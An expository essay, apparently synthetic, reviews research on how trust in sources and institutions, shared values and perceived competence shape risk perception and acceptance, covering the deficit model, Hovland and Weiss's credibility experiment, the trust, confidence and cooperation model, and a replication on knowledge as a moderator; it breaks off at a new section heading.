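# Trust in the Messenger and the Content of the Message in Hazard Communication

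## Source, message and the assumption that information is enough

Hazard communication is the exchange of information about things that can harm people, such as chemicals, medicines, power stations, foods and new technologies. Companies, government agencies, scientists, journalists and campaigners take part in it, and most of the people they address cannot check what they hear. Research on the subject grew partly out of disputes over nuclear power and partly from earlier psychological research on persuasion. Much of it concerns how much an audience responds to the evidence in a message and how much to the person or organization delivering it.

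Suppose that several hundred barrels of industrial solvent are leaking on an abandoned factory site, and people living nearby hear that the soil is dense clay, so the chemicals will not reach their wells. If the company that left the barrels says this, many residents will suspect it of trying to avoid a cleanup bill. The state environmental agency has geologists and no bill to avoid, but residents may remember that it found the barrels two years ago and kept quiet. A neighbour with her own well has good reason to care whether the claim is true, but probably no way of knowing. Whoever makes the statement, its truth depends on the soil. The barrels, the clay and the agency's silence come from a mock newspaper story used in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) to test whether an agency's conduct changes how dangerous a site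 seems to New Jersey residents.

### Judging a risk and accepting it

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, in this case the solvent. Risk is the chance of that harm combined with its severity. Perceived risk is how large a person judges the risk to be. Risk acceptance is a separate concept, meaning willingness to tolerate a hazard, a technology or a safety measure. A resident can think contamination very unlikely and still want the barrels removed because she gains nothing from them and nobody consulted her about them.

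Genetically modified (GM) food shows the same gap on a larger scale. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) analysed a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. The largest group, 62% of the sample, saw risk in GM food and no benefit, and 83% of them opposed it. Another 18% saw both risk and benefit, and about half of them still wanted the technology encouraged. Of the 14% who saw benefit and no risk, 81% were in favour, so roughly a fifth did not support food they considered useful and harmless.

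Across seven uses of biotechnology, perceived usefulness and moral acceptability predicted support much better than perceived risk did. Their standardized regression weights, which put all the predictors on a common scale, ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.35 for risk. In group discussions the same researchers held in ten countries, people asked why anyone should alter food when the shops were already full of it. If that is their objection, a statement about safety does not answer it, however accurate and credible it is.

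### The deficit model

Many experts explained the opposition differently. They considered the benefits of GM crops indisputable, so they concluded that the public must have misjudged the risks. This reasoning follows the deficit model, which assumes that people misjudge a hazard because they lack information and will judge it correctly once informed. The term comes from the model's critics. Nerlich (2017) looked for its origin and found no disparagement of the public in the 1985 British report to which it is usually traced. She found the model set out in a 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne, who illustrated it with an example from a book on the risks of power production.

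The assumption that information is enough was a reasonable one. Surveys in the 1980s found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, and *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) sums up the belief of the period as "the more you know, the more you love it". *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) points out that scientists learn to change their minds when the data change and tend to expect the same of everyone else, while few science degrees include any training in how people form opinions. The assumption also suits policymakers, because one remedy, more education, seems to fit every dispute.

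People who know more about science tend to view it only slightly more favourably. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and estimated how closely scores on a science quiz went with favourable attitudes, holding age, sex and education constant. The average coefficient was 0.08, meaning that someone one standard deviation above the mean in knowledge was, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. The coefficient was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general and about zero for attitudes to GM food.

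These results weaken the model less than its critics sometimes suggest. The link between knowledge and attitudes was not significantly different for nuclear power than for science in general. Knowledge of biology and genetics, as opposed to general science, did predict attitudes to GM food; the coefficients that Allum and colleagues report add up to about 0.07. Knowledge, particularly of the specific subject, therefore explains some of the disagreement, but not most of it. Bauer and colleagues add that knowledge tends to make attitudes firmer, whether favourable or unfavourable, so an informed opponent may be harder to persuade than an uninformed one.

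In disputes over nuclear power and GM crops, experts kept meeting people who had heard their case and did not accept it. Undark's *To Sway Science Skeptics, First Listen to Them* (2018) describes the psychologist Paul Slovic's account of the nuclear debate, in which experts called the public's position irrational and even insane, while lay people were weighing social concerns that the experts' calculations left out. Britain's 2003 national debate on GM crops, "GM Nation?", included hundreds of public meetings and drew some 37,000 responses. According to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003), the more people engaged with the subject, the more their attitudes hardened. Participants distrusted both the government and the multinational companies, and they asked for information from sources they could trust.

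That finding deserves less weight, because people who give up an evening for a meeting about GM crops are seldom indifferent to them. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes an independent evaluation which concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling. Views were milder in a representative survey of 1,363 people, summarized in Ipsos' *GM Food*, where 45% agreed that GM crops could benefit consumers and 56% that they could benefit people in developing countries. But 85% also thought that too little was known about long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. People who answer this way want to know who will oversee the technology, and a leaflet on genetics does not tell them. Bauer and colleagues write that from the mid-1990s, researchers increasingly located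 the deficit in the institutions and in the public's trust in them.

### The same article under two names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on this point. Yale students received a booklet of four articles, on whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article came in a version for and a version against, with essentially the same facts in both, and ended with the name of its supposed author or periodical. Half the time this was a name the students trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on submarines, and half the time it was one they did not, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a questionnaire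 five days earlier, 93.7% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

Hovland and Weiss then counted the cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article and subtracted those in which it moved away.

| Topic | Net change, trusted source | Net change, distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% |
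| Steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 out of 4 on a quiz. They understood what *Pravda* was supposed to have printed but did not believe it. This is a problem for the deficit model, which treats conveying information as most of the task of communication.

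The table also shows that the source made no difference in the expected direction for cinemas. Antihistamines, the one topic that resembles a question about a hazard, show a gap of nine points with about 30 readers on each side, which is thin evidence. The students' prior opinions affected their judgement about as much as the source did. Among readers who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought its conclusion justified when it carried a trusted name and 51.2% when it carried a distrusted one. Among readers who did not already agree, 50.0% thought the conclusion justified when the article carried a trusted name.

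Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving both 12 to 14% above the starting point. This late rise for a distrusted source is known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss argued that distrust at first stops people from accepting an argument, but not from learning it. Over time people stop connecting the argument with its source, and it can then persuade them. They expected no such rise where speaker and position are so closely tied that thinking of one brings the other to mind, and a chemical company defending its own barrels looks like such a case.

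They acknowledged that their readers were a captive audience of students and that, without a neutral source for comparison, they could not tell whether the trusted sources had made the message more persuasive or the distrusted ones had made it less so.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and three objects of trust

Source credibility is how much an audience believes a speaker, and researchers usually divide it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. Hovland and Weiss asked students only about trustworthiness, but the sources they compared differed in both respects, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Oppenheimer, for example, knew more physics than the staff of *Pravda*, and American students in 1951 had less reason to suspect him of propaganda.

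At the leaking site, expertise and trustworthiness can easily belong to different people. The company's toxicologist may understand the solvents better than anyone in town, but residents may dismiss everything she says because the company pays her. The neighbour with the well has no motive to mislead, but he cannot read a laboratory report. Renn and Levine, in *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, split trustworthiness further into objectivity, fairness, consistency and good will, and hold that strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. They also note that when someone publicly challenges a speaker's expertise, audiences judge the speaker by other things, such as suspected interests. This happens all the time in open controversies, where each side brings its own experts.

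The word "trust" is more ambiguous, because the literature uses it for attitudes toward three different things. A resident may trust a speaker, such as the official who answers her questions at a meeting. She may trust the institution that manages the hazard, such as the agency she depends on to test her well water next year. She may also be more or less trusting of people in general. These attitudes can differ, and many people like their local inspector but think his department is useless. Some models of trust in hazard managers also distinguish trust, which rests on shared values, from confidence, which rests on past performance.

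Hovland and Weiss measured trust in named authors and periodicals, while Gaskell and colleagues measured trust in institutions by asking whether government, industry and shops were doing a good job for society on biotechnology. A finding about trust in one kind of source can't be applied to another without further evidence.

### What surveys and experiments can each establish

The claim examined here is that credibility, shared values and institutional trust shape the acceptance of risk more than the information conveyed does. Because the claim is comparative, showing that trust matters is not enough to support it. The claim is about acceptance, so a study that measures only perceived risk provides indirect evidence. The claim is also causal, and most of the difficulty lies in establishing causation.

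Surveys consistently find that trust and attitudes to a hazard are correlated. In the European data, each additional point on the index of trust was associated with about 50% higher odds of seeing benefit without risk in GM food, rather than benefit with risk. One explanation, the causal account, is that trust in those who manage a hazard lowers perceived risk and makes people more accepting. But people who already dislike GM food may distrust the firms that sell it for that reason, which would produce the same survey results. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) reports an experiment with 1,405 consumers designed to separate these two explanations. The experiment randomly assigned readers to different versions of the text, so their earlier opinions would differ between groups only by chance. A difference in their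 answers beyond what chance would produce must therefore come from the versions.

Sandman and colleagues reported both correlational and experimental evidence in one paper, and the two did not match. In their first study, 86 residents read about the barrels and about a planned waste incinerator. The official in the story was either open and respectful or secretive and dismissive, while the facts about the risk stayed the same. Distrust of the official correlated with the perceived seriousness of the risk at about 0.6, which is very high for this kind of data. Yet changing the official's behaviour barely moved perceived seriousness, far less than the correlation alone would suggest. For the barrels, it rose from 4.18 to 4.59 on a six-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the change for the incinerator was smaller.

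A second study, with 156 residents, made the official much ruder, added a furious crowd and did not let readers look back at the text. This time, seriousness rose from 2.65 to 4.96. The technical information was not quite identical in the two versions, although Sandman and colleagues describe it that way. In the friendly version the official hands out a list of every chemical on the site, while in the hostile one the exact contents of the barrels remain unknown. Readers might reasonably worry more about unknown chemicals, regardless of the official's manners.

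The third study, of a solvent spill, had 595 usable responses and a more realistic contrast. Bad conduct by the agency, together with angry neighbours, raised perceived risk by 0.76 on an index running from 3 to 18, but did not affect readers' willingness to pay $500 for a water test. Extra technical detail had no effect, although this was a weak test because readers did not notice that there was more of it. Making the spill about 100,000 times worse had no significant effect on the index either, but readers of the more serious story judged the same conduct by the agency less appropriate. Here the size of the hazard changed people's view of its managers, which is the reverse of what the causal account describes, and influence in that direction would also produce a correlation in a survey.

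Experiments are limited too, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to twenty years of dealings with a real agency. Sandman's readers encountered a fictional official once, in a newspaper story about a town where they did not live. If trust builds up mostly over many years, a weak result from a single story is little evidence of trust's full effect.

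## The trust, confidence and cooperation model

A resident near the leaking barrels might distrust the state agency because she thinks it cares more about avoiding blame than about protecting her well, or because she thinks it has good intentions but is bad at its job. She might give the agency the same low rating in a survey in either case, but the evidence that would change her mind depends on her reason. The trust, confidence and cooperation (TCC) model separates these two judgements and gives each its own causes. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) proposed the model in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* and tested it on whether people would accept electromagnetic fields, which phone masts and power lines produce, in their neighbourhood.

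### Two routes to cooperation

One route to cooperation is social trust, which *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines as willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and other matters of public health and safety. In the TCC model, people extend social trust to managers whose values seem similar to their own.

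*The What, How and When of Social Reliance* (Cvetkovich and Winter, 2007) describes how people decide whether to rely on a manager. People facing a problem have salient values, which are their ideas about what the goal should be and which means are acceptable. They infer the manager's values from what he says and does, and sometimes from how he looks, and compare them with their own. If the values match, they see him as one of their own group and rely on him. Cvetkovich and Winter think this is mostly a quick emotional reaction, which people start to reason about when asked to explain it. They add that honesty about motives is often a salient value too, so a manager who seems to be hiding his motives loses trust.

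Confidence is the other basis for cooperation. People look at a manager's record, such as its accidents, inspections and past forecasts, and expect similar performance in the future. They can do this without judging what the manager wants. For example, passengers can have confidence in a ferry whose captain they dislike.

Both routes lead to cooperation, a broad term that covers accepting a mast, following advice about a risk and even telling an interviewer that one trusts the authorities. A third link connects the two routes:

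```
information about values       →  judged value similarity  →  social trust  →  cooperation
information about performance  →  judged past performance  →  confidence    →  cooperation

social trust  →  how people judge past performance
```

In the trust, confidence and cooperation model, trust influences confidence, so people who trust a manager's motives may judge a poor record leniently, and people who distrust those motives may give little credit for a good one. According to *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008), the model includes this influence because of research on how people form impressions of each other, in which information about someone's morality tends to outweigh information about their performance. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report from the European Food Safety Authority, identifies this influence as the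 most important thing to know about the model.

The full model also allows for differences between individuals. Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle (2005), in *Perception of risk*, found that people with high general trust (a disposition to trust others) and high general confidence (a disposition to expect things to go well) saw less risk in new technologies.

### One mast, two operators

Suppose a company applies to put up a phone mast beside a primary school. It has run 200 masts for 15 years, and inspectors have never found one that exceeded the legal exposure limit. But residents think it would put a mast anywhere profitable.

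On the performance route, the record gives residents reason to expect that this mast will stay within the limit too. On the values route, social trust is low because residents want the children's exposure to be as low as possible and believe the company wants coverage at the lowest cost. Low social trust makes them less willing to accept the mast and also affects how they interpret the record. They may suspect that the company knew when the inspectors were coming, or that the industry influenced the limit, so their confidence ends up lower than the record alone would justify. Another set of clean measurements would not help the company much, because residents would view it with the same suspicion. Letting parents choose between three sites might help more, because it is evidence of what the company cares about.

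Now suppose the applicant is a village cooperative, and several of its directors have children at the school. In three years it has exceeded the limit twice and filed one safety report late. Residents believe the directors share their values, so social trust is high. The record ought to make confidence low, but neighbours who trust the directors may blame the breaches on inexperience. They could then accept a mast they would have been wiser to refuse, because sharing the parents' values does not make the directors better at running a transmitter.

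The model gives the direction of each influence, but the strength of each has to be estimated from data and can differ between disputes, so the model does not predict which of the two masts the residents would prefer. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, argue that the relation between trust and perceived risk depends mainly on how morally important people consider the issue and how much they think they know about it. They reject both the view that trust is always strongly related to perceived risk and the view that it hardly matters.

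### The Swiss survey

Siegrist and colleagues tested the model in 2002 with a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,313 Swiss residents aged 18 to 74. Cooperation meant accepting electromagnetic fields in the neighbourhood. They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw a diagram of arrows between the things they have measured and a program estimates the strength of each arrow. The model fits if the correlations it implies are close to those in the answers. After minor modifications the fit was very good, and Siegrist and colleagues concluded that both trust and confidence affected cooperation.

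Twyman and colleagues point out that two results did not match the original diagram. Judgements of past performance were only weakly linked to confidence, and social trust directly affected confidence. Some respondents seem to have been confident in the managers because they trusted them, without thinking much about the managers' record. Siegrist and colleagues suggested that people knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge how well anyone had managed them, and relied on trust instead.

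Earle and Siegrist tested this explanation in a 2006 questionnaire that covered one familiar and one unfamiliar risk. With the familiar risk, past performance was more closely linked to confidence, as the explanation predicts. With the unfamiliar risk, the Swiss pattern did not quite return, because the weak link was now between confidence and cooperation. Twyman and colleagues treat these results as a few anomalies among questionnaire studies that generally support the model. That is a fair reading, but both weak links were on the performance route, which is half of the model.

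A good fit also doesn't establish the direction of causation, and neither did the surveys on GM food. Suppose that value similarity and trust correlate at 0.6, and trust and acceptance at 0.5. If shared values produce trust and trust produces acceptance, with nothing else involved, then value similarity and acceptance should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. But people might instead trust the operator because they already accept masts, and attribute good values to it because they trust it. The predicted correlation is again 0.3, so the survey would fit both explanations equally well.

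Another limitation of the diagram is that both kinds of information in it are about the manager. It leaves out evidence about the hazard, such as what radio waves do to the body. A study can therefore confirm every arrow without showing whether trust matters more than that evidence. In the model, trust itself depends on information, so "trust or information" is partly a false choice. Residents who learn that the company rejected a safer site to save money have received information, and it may well change their minds.

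The relationship between trust and perceived risk may depend on who is trusted and on the hazard. *Trust and the communication of flood risks* uses survey data to model value similarity as a cause of trust, separately for local government, emergency volunteers and neighbours. Trust in local government went with a lower perceived flood risk to the municipality (path coefficient −0.41) and to the respondent's own building (−0.33), but was almost unrelated to the perceived risk of climate change (0.02). This would make sense if people consider whether a particular manager can deal with a particular hazard, since a town council can do something about drains and flood walls but very little about the climate. Trust in volunteers went with a slightly higher perceived flood risk to the municipality (0.16), perhaps because people who know volunteers hear more from them about flooded cellars.

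The study defines cooperation too broadly by counting perceived risk as a form of it. Someone who worries less about floods because they trust the council may also be less likely to buy sandbags, which the council is unlikely to consider cooperation.

### Shared values and accurate advice in an experiment

Twyman and colleagues wanted to vary values and performance independently, which a survey can't do. They asked 152 students at University College London, with a median age of 19, to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining, riding a motorbike and taking ecstasy. For each activity, the students saw one estimate from a government agency and one from a consumer organization. Both advisers were unbiased, but one adviser's estimates varied around the true figure with a standard deviation of 5% and the other's with a standard deviation of 20%. The more accurate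 adviser was the government agency for half the students and the consumer organization for the other half.

In the first 16 rounds, students saw the true figure after making their own estimate, so they could learn which adviser to rely on. The results come from the remaining 16 rounds, in which students received no feedback.

To vary whether advisers shared a student's values, the researchers first asked students whether they agreed with five statements, including "money matters more than most things" and "people should be more moral". Students then saw a photograph of each adviser beside a short description of the adviser's values. One adviser had given the same answers as the student to all five statements, and the other had given the opposite answers. The like-minded adviser was the more accurate one for half the students and the less accurate one for the rest. The researchers separately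 varied whether the adviser in the photograph was of the student's own sex and age group. Afterwards, students rated the like-minded advisers as closer to them in values, at 5.54 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.29 for the others.

The study measured trust in two ways. Stated trust came from ratings at the end of the experiment. Revealed trust came from the estimates themselves, using this formula:

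revealed trust in the better adviser = distance from the worse adviser's figure ÷ sum of the distances from both figures

If the better adviser says 102 deaths per million, the worse one says 120 and the student settles on 108, the student's estimate is 6 away from the better adviser's and 12 away from the worse one's. Revealed trust is then 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the student gave both advisers equal weight.

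| More accurate adviser | Stated trust | Revealed trust |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Consumer organization | 0.55 | 0.58 |

All four averages were significantly above 0.5, so students relied more on the adviser with the better record. They relied on that adviser even more when the adviser shared their values (F(1,143) = 9.29, p < 0.01). That test statistic implies that value similarity accounted for about 6% of the variation left after the other factors, a modest effect. The effects of accuracy and values did not depend on each other, as the model predicts if the two routes are separate. However, this result does not support the idea that trust influences how people interpret performance.

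The students made surprisingly little use of what they had learned about accuracy. When two unbiased advisers make independent errors of 5% and 20%, the most accurate combination gives about 94% of the weight to the better one. The students gave it around 60%. They had only sixteen rounds to learn which adviser was better, so other things could easily influence them too, including whether the adviser thought money mattered.

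The values in this experiment, such as opinions about money, had nothing to do with how many people die from hazards such as hang-gliding, so they were not salient values in Cvetkovich and Winter's sense. The result may mean that even irrelevant agreement builds trust. But students also relied more on advisers of their own sex and age group (F(1,143) = 5.62, p < 0.025), so they may have preferred people who resembled them. The experiment shows that similarity matters, but it is less clear whether shared values matter in the way the model describes.

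The failure to find that trust affects how people interpret performance is weak evidence that it doesn't. Each combination of conditions had only 19 students, too few to detect anything but a large interaction. The feedback was also a number on a screen, which leaves little to interpret, whereas a mast operator's clean inspection record can mean several things to someone who suspects the company. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter*, criticize the assumption that the effects of competence and character add up. They used a modified trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, and they treat character as changing how much competence counts. There is good reason to expect this, because skill is reassuring only in someone who intends to use it on one's behalf, and an operator who wants to hide a breach is worse if skilled than if clumsy.

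Revealed trust also separated the two advisers slightly better than stated trust did. Twyman and colleagues conclude that asking people whom they trust is a misleading way to find out whom they rely on. If so, that is a problem for research on trust in hazard managers, because most of it relies on that question. However, the gap was only three or four hundredths, and the two scores do not have a common scale. A student who rates one adviser 5 out of 7 and the other 4 gets a stated trust score of 0.56, and there is no reason to expect this to equal the score from her estimates. Twyman and colleagues also note that the ratings were fewer, came later and relied on memory.

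The experiment also does not show whether shared values or a good record matters more, because the answer depends on how large a difference the researchers build into each. Even like-minded students would presumably have stopped listening to an adviser who was wrong by half every time. The students also had nothing at stake, since they were only estimating a number and not deciding whether to accept a mast.

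### Relational and calculative trust

Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, reviewed the research on trust in hazard managers and compared it with a consensus in other fields that there are two kinds of trust. Relational trust, which Earle identifies with social trust, depends on the relationship between the person who trusts and the person trusted. Calculative trust, which he calls confidence, depends on the other party's past behaviour, constraints on its future behaviour, or both. He found that most studies of trust in hazard managers were at least partly consistent with this consensus.

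Including constraints makes confidence broader than it was in the mast example. A company with no record can still inspire confidence if the law allows a regulator to switch off its masts and fine it heavily. Cvetkovich and Winter describe similar "relational assurances", which include past performance, enforced laws, fair procedures, accountability and the chance to have a say. Their example is the auction site eBay, where buyers send money to strangers without needing to know whether they share the same values, because buyers can see a seller's ratings and can have a payment held back until they are satisfied with the goods.

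In the TCC model, trust affects confidence from the start, whereas Cvetkovich and Winter think that most people rely on assurances and begin to ask about character when these seem to fail. Before September 2001, most airline passengers relied on security checks and crew training without thinking about who was sitting next to them. After the hijackings, many began to scrutinize the people around them, and passengers on one plane refused to fly until a man they distrusted had got off. If Cvetkovich and Winter are right, a mast operator that residents consider greedy could work undisturbed for years and then face questions about its motives after its first accident.

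The two accounts may describe different situations. Cvetkovich and Winter's passengers had flown before and already had assurances they could lose, but many of the Swiss respondents probably had no opinion of anyone's record on electromagnetic fields.

### Telling the two apart in surveys

Some researchers doubt that surveys can separate trust from confidence, because people who think well of an authority's intentions generally think well of its competence too. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, note that the two are so strongly correlated in people's responses to risk that the statistical differences between them are marginal. They used similar questions themselves, asking people how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating a hazard and how far they thought the authorities were motivated to prevent its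 negative consequences. Someone who has never dealt with the regulator of pesticides may well answer both from a single general impression.

High correlation between trust and confidence also makes estimates of their separate effects unreliable. When two predictors correlate at 0.9, the margin of error on each one's effect is about 2.3 times as wide as if they were unrelated. A survey can then show that trust and confidence together predict acceptance but leave each one's contribution very uncertain. *Trust and Confidence* (Siegrist, 2010), by one of the model's developers, discusses the difficulty of distinguishing the two in research.

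A related difficulty is that the measures of value similarity may partly measure trust itself. In the scale that Twyman and colleagues borrowed from Earle and Cvetkovich, respondents say whether an organization "acts as I would" or "acts against me", and whether it supports or opposes their views. Someone who agrees that an agency acts as they would is close to saying that they trust it. In two earlier surveys about an agency managing nuclear waste, scores on this scale correlated with trust at 0.66 and 0.68, and some of that correlation may come from this overlap. In the experiment, where the researchers decided which advisers shared the students' values, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.30. Twyman and colleagues suggest that this is because their students judged a much wider variety of hazards. Another possible explanation is that people in real disputes infer an agency's values from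 whether they already like what it does.

Studies that use the model do not always mean the same thing by confidence. *HIV risk perception, trust and PrEP adherence among participants*, an analysis of interviews from a prevention trial in South Africa, describes it as belief in one's own abilities or those of one's team, a meaning that has little to do with a regulator's record.

Defenders of the model can reply that if trust affects confidence, the two should usually rise and fall together, and that this doesn't make them the same thing. But a model that counts both separate effects and a strong correlation in its favour is hard to prove wrong with a survey. Twyman and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence for the distinction. For half of the students, the more accurate adviser had opposing values and the less accurate one shared theirs, while for the other half accuracy and shared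 values went together. Comparing the two halves showed that accuracy and values each had a separate effect. So the distinction is real at least where people receive separate evidence about the two, as they would with a greedy company that has a spotless record. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, argues that researchers should ask which form of trust people rely on in a given situation, and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people asked.

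## Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Few people who eat food grown with pesticides know what dose of any pesticide is harmful, but many have an opinion of the regulator. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that such people use trust in place of knowledge. They hypothesized that when people know little about a hazard, their trust in the authorities managing it determines how much risk and benefit they see in it. Trust would be unrelated to these judgments among people who know a lot about the hazard, because they do not need to rely on the authorities.

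In statistical terms, knowledge is a moderator, meaning that it changes the strength of the link between two other things. Researchers can test this by estimating an equation such as:

```
perceived risk = a + b × trust + c × knowledge + d × (trust × knowledge)
```

If knowledge is scored so that zero is average, b measures the link between trust and perceived risk for someone of average knowledge, and d measures how much that link changes with each one-point increase in knowledge. Trust usually goes with lower perceived risk, so b should be negative. The hypothesis requires d to be positive and large enough to bring the link close to zero among people who know a lot.

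### Ninety-one students and 25 hazards

Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 91 American students about 25 hazardous technologies and activities, such as microwave ovens. For each one, the students rated its risks and benefits to society, their confidence in the authorities regulating it, and how much they knew about its risks and benefits, from almost nothing to a lot. The knowledge scores are therefore self-assessments, which might not match the results of a quiz. The question about confidence in the authorities is also ambiguous. Pauer and colleagues, who reused it, class it as a measure of trust in competence, which would be closer to confidence than to social trust in the trust, confidence and cooperation model.

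Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that trust correlated strongly with perceived risk and benefit for hazards that the students knew little about, but found no significant correlations for hazards the students felt they knew well. Students also tended to see risky things as less beneficial, and this tendency weakened when the researchers held trust constant. For example, a student who distrusts the regulator of a chemical may well rate the chemical as both dangerous and useless.

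The lack of a significant correlation for the familiar hazards does not rule out a modest link between trust and perceived risk. With only 91 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 in either direction to count as significant.

### Differences between hazards and differences between people

Siegrist and Cvetkovich found a difference between hazards, but their hypothesis about what goes on in a person does not follow from it. Suppose that trust and perceived risk correlate at −0.5 for herbicides and at zero for bicycles, and that each figure is the same among people who know a lot about the hazard and people who know little. Most people know more about bicycles than about herbicides. A researcher comparing the two hazards would therefore find a stronger correlation where average knowledge is lower, yet teaching someone about herbicides would not make her rely on trust any less.

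Control, rather than knowledge, might explain why trust matters more for herbicides than for bicycles, since cyclists largely control their own safety while regulators decide which herbicides farmers may spray. In the ratings that Pauer and colleagues collected, people felt they knew more about bicycles than about herbicides (5.30 compared with 2.95 on a seven-point scale), but they were also more satisfied with their control over bicycles (4.09 compared with 2.56). Either difference could explain the pattern. Climate change separates the two explanations, because people felt well informed about it (5.45) but had far less control over it than they wanted (2.01).

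A better test is whether the same person relies less on trust when judging hazards she feels she knows well. Finding out how learning more would change that reliance would still take an experiment or repeated surveys of the same people.

### The replication

Pauer and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 with 1,070 people: 446 American online workers and 624 students in Germany and the Netherlands. They kept the original questions almost word for word and added eight hazards to the original 25, for a total of 35,310 sets of ratings. They registered their main analysis in advance and excluded 186 people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast. They compared each person's ratings with their own average, so that people who rate everything high would not distort the result, and allowed for some hazards seeming riskier than others to everyone.

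As in the original study, people who had more trust in the authorities responsible for a hazard saw less risk in it and more benefit. But the link between trust and risk was slightly stronger where people felt they knew more, contrary to the hypothesis, and the link with benefit hardly depended on knowledge. The table gives the standardized link between trust and each judgement for people one standard deviation below the average in knowledge, at the average, and one standard deviation above it. The last row does the same for personal control.

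| | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: trust and perceived risk | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Knowledge: trust and perceived benefit | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Personal control: trust and perceived risk | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

Pauer and colleagues describe the result for risk as a reversal. The change from −0.15 to −0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but with so many ratings even a trivial difference can be, and this one has little practical meaning. The −0.18 itself matters more, because under the hypothesis it should be close to zero. In the equation above, b was −0.16, so d would have had to be about +0.16 to cancel it. The estimate of d was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to −0.01.

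Pauer and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only the original 25 hazards, when they used the original method of comparing correlations, and when they adjusted for age, education, gender, political conservatism and living in the United States. They also found it when they replaced trust in the authorities' competence with trust in their motives. However, the results for individual hazards varied a good deal. Asteroid impacts showed the pattern that Siegrist and Cvetkovich had predicted, and bicycles showed the opposite.

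Authorities warn about some hazards and reassure people about others. Someone who knows little about a virus and trusts the health ministry may see more risk in it because of that trust, so a study that looks only for lower perceived risk could miss that person's reliance on the ministry. Pauer and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the results also contradicted the hypothesis for hazards that authorities seldom warn about, such as microwave ovens.

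Some studies of acceptance give the hypothesis more support. Pauer and colleagues cite four studies that found the predicted pattern, three on support for policies on student loans and pollution and one on self-reported compliance with COVID-19 rules. Other studies of behaviour in the pandemic gave mixed results. Knowledge may therefore still affect how much trust matters when people decide what to support or obey, but the evidence is patchy.

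### Personal control and the passage of time

Pauer and colleagues suggest instead that people rely on trust when they lack control. People who can do nothing about a threat depend on those who can, so how dangerous they think it is should depend on how much they trust those people. The survey asked people how much personal control they had over each hazard, from much less than they would like to much more. Trust was more closely linked to perceived risk where people had less control than they wanted.

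This difference, −0.13 compared with −0.10, is about as small as the one for knowledge, and Pauer and colleagues had not specified the analysis in advance. If the reversal for knowledge is too small to matter, so is this difference. The difference was larger for hazards people encountered often, at −0.27 with low control and −0.20 with high control. For hazards they seldom encountered, control made no difference.

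*Trust is good, control is better* (2024), by some of the same researchers, had already reported the pattern in three surveys of 1,938 people in total, on the coronavirus, climate change and the suffering of farmed animals. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people thought they knew. It held for the belief that government bodies wanted to avert the threat, but not for beliefs about other parties. Among people who lacked control, those who trusted government more also tended to see less of a threat and, through that, to do less about it and give less support to policies against it. These were again one-off surveys, so they do not establish what causes what.

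The results may also differ because the replication came 22 years after the original study. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the internet may have made people less dependent on the authorities' word. In 2000, a student curious about food preservatives had fewer ways to look them up. The original result may also have been a fluke, which is more likely with 91 students than with 1,070 people. One new survey cannot distinguish these explanations. The internet would explain why people rely less on trust when they know little, but it does not easily explain why trust still matters to people who feel well informed.

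A simpler reason for this may be that people learned much of what they feel they know from sources they trusted. Someone who rates herself well informed about vaccines has probably read what health agencies and newspapers say about them but never examined trial data. Her knowledge would then depend on her trust in those sources, and a high knowledge score would not mean that she could do without that trust.

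### Experts who also rely on trust

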